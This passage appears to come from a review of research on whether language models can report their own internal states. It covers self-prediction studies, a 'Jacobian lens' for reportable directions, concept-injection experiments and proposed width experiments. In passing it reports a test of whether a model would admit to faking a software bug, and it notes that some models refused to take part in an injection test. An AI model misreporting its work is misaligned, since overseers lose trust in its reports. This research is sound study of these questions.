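The other test concerned probabilities. A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict a 70% probability that the second character of its answer is "a". After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, its predicted probabilities were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about the other probabilities.

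Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer to a question about a Japanese mountain, a model could compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract "u" in later ones. This wouldn't require a stored self-model, because the same layers that answer the question would also supply the information for the self-report.

This explanation fits the failures too. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of an answer, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Such answers take many forward passes, which a single pass usually cannot reproduce. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted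 Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song and colleagues object that Binder's comparison doesn't control for how similar the models are. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so its answers could match its own behaviour best even without special access to itself. They therefore compared models with very similar ones, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting values.

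One study tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on grammar and word prediction. For grammar, it measured how much more probability a model gave one sentence than another, and also asked the model which sentence was better. It then checked whether the model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched a similar model's probabilities.

The models showed no self-advantage. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near twin's probabilities. The word-prediction tests gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models could not agree merely because both knew the correct answer. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the models usually identified the grammatical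 sentence both through their probabilities and when asked.

For grammar, this may be because the information isn't ready when the model needs it. The probability of a sentence combines the probabilities of all its tokens, and the unembedding calculates each of these after the last layer. To report the total, a model would have to keep a running record of it in the stream, which ordinary training is unlikely to reward. That explanation is weaker for word prediction, where the model only needs to compare two possible next words. But Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also showed little ability before such training, so the two studies could both be right.

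Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find a self-advantage without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting one of the first ten words of an answer
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model will choose after reasoning
- identifying which of five versions of a question led to an answer
- giving clues from which a new copy of the model can guess a secret word

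On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The benchmark avoids questions with standard answers, so general knowledge is less helpful, but it doesn't control for similarity between models, which Song and colleagues did. All the models also scored above 90% on the secret-word task, so it doesn't distinguish well between them.

In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were more accurate than predictions based on its immediate choices. This could mean that it represented its later choice in advance, but being asked to predict might just have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. The same study's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to the second explanation. Asking for a prediction spread one layer's attention over more of the dilemma, and copying that attention pattern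 into a run without the request reproduced about 24% of the change that the request caused in the model's choice.

They also trained Qwen3-8B to respond to prompts with random labels and found that it could then answer questions about what its first word would be. This is weak evidence of self-prediction, because they restricted the model's output to the 50 labels. A model that had only learned to associate each prompt with its label could give the correct answer whenever the prompt appeared inside a question.

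Other recent comparisons disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-weight models to judge claims about how their answers would change under different conditions. Their predictions improved substantially, but each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different model families did, even when those models were stronger. Access to private reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering. Testing explanations from a near twin of the model would show how much of the advantage comes from similarity.

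## How much of its internal state can a language model report at once?

A language model's state contains far more information than a flag for "I can answer this", which takes at most one bit. To report part of its state, the model must hold that part in a form that later layers can turn into words, and its answer must depend on that part. Researchers have estimated how much of the residual stream is in such a form by finding directions that make particular words more likely. They have also tested the whole path from state to answer by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking the model what it detects.

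### Directions that make a word more likely

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for finding these directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose we nudge the stream at layer ℓ and position t slightly in some direction. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at position t and at every later position. For a small nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over many contexts:

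J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the stream at layer ℓ, and its dot product with the stream vector there estimates how strongly that vector disposes the model to output that token at the current position or a later one. Sorting the tokens by this score gives a readable list of words for any position and layer. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

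The averaging separates a state's general tendency to make the model produce a word from its effect in one text, but it can also hide real effects. In the small network from the first section, changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when *b* is 0 and lowers it by 1 when *b* is 1, so the average effect is zero even though the output depends on *a*. The lens could likewise miss a state that the model can report if that state favours different words in different contexts.

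In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top words changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither number. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few, so the capacity measurements concern the layers in between.

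### Twenty-five directions but only a few ideas

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active directions by approximating each stream vector as a sum of K lens directions with positive weights. They increased K until adding a lens direction improved the approximation less than adding a random one. They then tested how many separate words they could find with the lens while the model read lists of 80 words.

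| Measurement in the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Active lens directions at one position and layer (median) | About 25 |
| Variance they explain, beyond random directions | Never more than 10% |
| Unrelated list words present at one position, in any layer | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at one position, in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

The 10% is a share of variance, which measures how widely activations spread, so it doesn't mean that the model can report a tenth of what it represents. A direction with little variance can carry important information. Counting in bits gives a much smaller share. If we use the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 405B, choosing 25 of its 128,256 tokens takes about 340 bits, ignoring how strongly each is active. That is about 0.13% of the 262,144 bits its stream vector nominally holds.

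The 25 directions also overlap in meaning. After reading only "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its top words. For the lists, the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at each comma, and this number stayed constant as the list grew. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which makes all its members more likely, rather than remembering 80 separate items. When the list switched to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

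The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain-based version of global workspace theory, which inspired the search for these directions. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that 25 concepts is high compared with the three or four items that human working memory usually holds. They suspect that counting tokens inflates the figure, because several tokens can describe aspects of one object or scene. They suggest the content may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of separate items. The list results, which appeared after their first draft, support their view.

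They also expected entry into a workspace to be all or nothing. Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by replacing a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold. The stream had therefore lost most of the information about how ambiguous the input was by the time the content was available for report.

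### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the active lens directions, which explain little of the variance, are a minor by-product of the model's processing. To isolate the representation of a concept, they took the stream vector just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into an approximation built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance.

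Next they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. During the run, they swapped either the lens part or the remainder of the vector for the model's choice with the same part of the vector for another item in the category. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders. Swapping the lens directions for the two words themselves succeeded in 88% of trials.

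The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size. Because the remainder is nearly four times as long as the lens part in an unmodified run, this could understate its normal influence. But when they added each part to the stream and asked the model to name the added concept, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength. Its small effect in the swap test also disappeared when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so the remainder had been acting through those directions.

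The lens directions also affect unspoken steps, which is more surprising than their effect on reports, since the researchers chose them for their effect on words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the lens part of the unspoken concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of it did so in 28%, or 6% when the lens directions were held fixed.

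Other processing doesn't depend on these directions. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while the lens showed no number for their length. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions and the model answered correctly. The model can therefore use information about its text that isn't in a reportable form, and a question can make that information reportable.

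Most of the content the lens finds is about the text or the task, but some of it seems to describe the model's own processing. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, but none of these words appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. In the same model before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the rates were 30% and 17% when it was told not to think about the concept. These words could record a failed attempt at control, but the researchers did not show that the failure produces them, and the instruction alone might. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the same directions also carry information about the model's confidence, its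 errors and the limits of its knowledge.

### What the lens cannot find

The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. For "photosynthesis" it finds only the fragment "phot", and for "prompt injection" it gives two words that a reader has to combine. Its output is also unordered, so if "dog", "man" and "bites" were all active, it would not show who bit whom. The model might represent such relations in the stream and be able to report them, but the count of 25 directions would not include them.

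Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions of the original lens. The first averages the activations that precede each of about 12,700 common words, so it can handle words of several tokens. It found and swapped concepts about equally well regardless of how many tokens they had, whereas the original lens got much worse with longer words. But it sometimes skips an intermediate step and reports the final answer too early. The second uses a trained model to propose short phrases. For a prompt about a painkiller overdose, one of its phrases was "this dosage be toxic".

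The phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5 after the researchers rescaled the activations to even out the variance in different directions. The 10% limit comes from Sonnet 4.5 without that rescaling, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that part of the limit comes from the single-word vocabulary. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers do not know whether the early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to read it there. They have not established how the number of active concepts changes with a model's size.

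### Learning labels from one's own activations

Another approach is to ask which directions a model can learn to report from examples. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) motivates this question with an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using several parallel processes, one of which estimates that the sum is near 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described steps that didn't match these processes.

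The sentences in the sorting task from the previous section described moral or immoral behaviour. The researchers averaged the stream of Llama-3.1-8B over each sentence and labelled the sentence 0 or 1 according to where the average fell along a chosen direction. Some directions came from a classifier trained to recognise immoral behaviour. Others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variance they explain.

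The model learned the morality direction fastest and reported it best. It did better on the principal components that explained more variance. Its accuracy was well below that of an ideal observer of the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the directions a model can report span a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the full stream.

The two controls from the previous section, an arbitrary direction and a classifier that saw only the input, undermine this conclusion. Singh and colleagues produced the arbitrary direction by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier that defines it. Each sentence's activations still gave it a definite label, though the labels no longer tracked morality. If the model were reading its activations, it should have predicted these labels almost as well as the moral ones, but its accuracy collapsed. The larger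 Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

A model can therefore do well on the reporting task by detecting that one group of sentences is about harming people. In that case, the task measures which directions correspond to recognisable properties of text. Failure on arbitrary directions doesn't prove that the model lacks access to them, because the model must first infer which direction the labels refer to. The labels on 256 sentences supply at most 256 bits, while a direction in this model's stream has 4,096 coordinates. The reportable space may be small, but the experiment doesn't measure its size.

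### Adding a concept and asking about it

Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding something to the activations that is absent from the text. Lindsey (2026) does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method he calls concept injection. He records the activations for text that involves a concept, subtracts those for neutral text, and adds the difference to the stream during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" on some trials and asks whether it detects one. When he added a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

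Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models did so less often. In the example with capital letters, the model reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey also requires that a report come from a representation of the state, rather than from the state directly causing the model to output a word. A yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts makes such a representation more likely, but he acknowledges he didn't show one directly.

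Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two open models. They counted only coherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the right concept, best layer | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models were much better at detecting an injected concept than at naming it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas we would expect them to resemble the injected concept if the models had partial information about it. In another experiment, placing the concept's name in the earlier conversation raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.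 The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

Even detection carries little information. If half of all trials contain an injection, a detector that catches 53.9% of them without false alarms provides about a third of a bit per trial. At Lindsey's 20% detection rate, it provides about a tenth of a bit. Finding no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

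An added vector might also make a model more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple questions whose answer is clearly no. But with the strongest injections at layer 30, in 29% of trials Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Its detection rate exceeded the rates for these control questions only at some layers.

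Singh and colleagues then tested what models detect when they correctly report an injected thought. In an added condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but added no vector to its activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often chose an injected thought. When the choices also included manipulation of the prompt, Llama was near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also passed the simpler test and failed the harder one.

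A model that confuses the two conditions might still be reporting something true about itself, because an odd prompt can also put its activations in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its state without knowing what caused it. But a detector that responds to anything unusual could also work without representing the state as its own. Both studies suggest that these models can report an anomaly more easily than its content or source.

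The lens results offer a possible reason. The open models might detect a large disturbance but be able to name only a small fraction of it. When Gurnee and colleagues added a single lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials, though the task was easier because they had already started its answer with a claim of detection. Lindsey's method instead adds the full difference between two sets of activations. If such vectors are similar in the open models, more than 90% of their variance lies outside the reportable part. Adding only that unreportable part and asking whether the model detects anything would test this explanation.

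### Is the stream too narrow?

The experiments measure different things, but in all of them the reportable content is much less than the stream could hold. The packing experiments suggested that a model could use about 7% of a vector's nominal bits, or 18,000 bits at the width of Llama 3.1 405B. Choosing 25 tokens takes 340 bits, about 2% of that.

The bounds for linear readouts are tighter. With a width of 16,384 and a million possible features, a linear readout can read any set of eight active features and most random sets of 130. The 25 lens directions measured fall between these numbers, but they are only some of the active features, and the bounds count all of them.

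We can make the comparison fairer by treating the rest of the stream as noise. Suppose the reportable concepts share 10% of the squared length of the stream vector equally, and the other 90% points in a random direction. With 25 concepts and a width of 16,384, each concept's readout is about 8.5 times the typical noise. The largest readout expected by chance among 128,000 possible tokens is about 4.9 times the noise. Concepts would become hard to distinguish from chance when about 75 are active, or about 40 at half that width. These figures are rough because real activations are not random, but they suggest that 25 is within a factor of three of the limit.

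Width could therefore matter if the 10% share is fixed, but nothing in the calculation fixes it. If reportable concepts took up 30% of the squared length, the network could keep about four times as many readable. An explanation based on width is incomplete without a reason why their share is so small.

### Does training reward longer reports?

Predicting text may not require many unrelated concepts to be ready for report at one position, because a passage usually has one topic and a transformer can retrieve earlier material through attention. The list experiment never required the model to keep the earlier words available at the current comma. The figure of six may therefore reflect how many words were useful for the task, and it might be higher in a task that required more.

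Some results fit this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to hold two unrelated concepts in mind while it copied a sentence. The two appeared together at single tokens about as often as their separate rates would predict. A concept and an unfinished calculation rarely shared a token, and the calculated answer appeared somewhere in the response 72% of the time, down from 95%. The conflict therefore depended on the work involved, not only on the number of items. But two concepts are too few to locate any limit on how many the model can hold at once.

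Training can also change which concepts become reportable. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens during uninterrupted tasks. On a test of whether the model would admit to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the new directions raised it back to 0.22. The researchers did not measure whether training increased the number of concepts active at once.

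The reportable directions already exist before post-training, so training on text prediction is enough to create them. Post-training affects whether the model uses them in answers about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part in the injection test, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better.

### Losses between the state and the answer

A model may have information about its internal state but lose it before it answers. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which a model denied an injection that had taken place. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers suppressed the difference. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", an injection lowered the ratio, so a general tendency towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

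When a concept is injected at one position, attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copy lens directions between positions. Switching these heads off reduced how often the model named the injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

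This shows that reports depend on a few heads, but not that those heads limit how much the model can report. To test for a limit, an experimenter would have to add more and more concepts and see whether the heads stop carrying them while the concepts are still readable at their original position.

The output also limits how much a model can report at once, since one token from Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits. Naming six unrelated concepts takes at least six tokens, and each comes from a new forward pass with its own stream vector. The model can still attend to the original position, but the tokens it has produced also become part of its input and may change what it says next. A limit on how much a model lists therefore doesn't show that the same limit applies to how much it has available at one moment.

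The three explanations can all be partly right. A model learns to report its internal state through training, and its width affects how hard it is to keep more concepts readable.

### Varying the width at fixed training

To separate them, researchers could train several models on the same text for the same number of steps, with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Wider models usually have more weights and perform better, so the researchers would need to keep the total number of weights constant by using fewer feed-forward units as the width grows. They would then add one, two, four or more unrelated concepts at one position and count, each time, how many an outside readout can recover, how many the lens finds and how many the model can report.

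| Change to the experiment | If width is the limit | If training is the limit | If the path is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width, keep the training | Reports cover 1.4 to 2 times as many concepts | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the width, train the model to report several added concepts | Little change | More concepts | More only if training improves the path |
| Copy the concepts directly to the position where the answer begins | Little change | Little change | More concepts |

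The range of 1.4 to 2 comes from the bounds on linear readouts. The lower figure applies to every possible set of concepts, and the higher one to most random sets. Comparing the outside readout with the model's answers would help locate the loss. If the readout recovered 16 concepts and the model could report only two, the stream must have had room for more than two.

The researchers could restart the model from the same state many times and ask about one concept in each run, including some they had not added. The correct answers minus the false alarms would show how many concepts were available for report at that moment, even if the model could never list them all in one answer. Asking for a list would mix this limit with any loss of concepts while the model writes.
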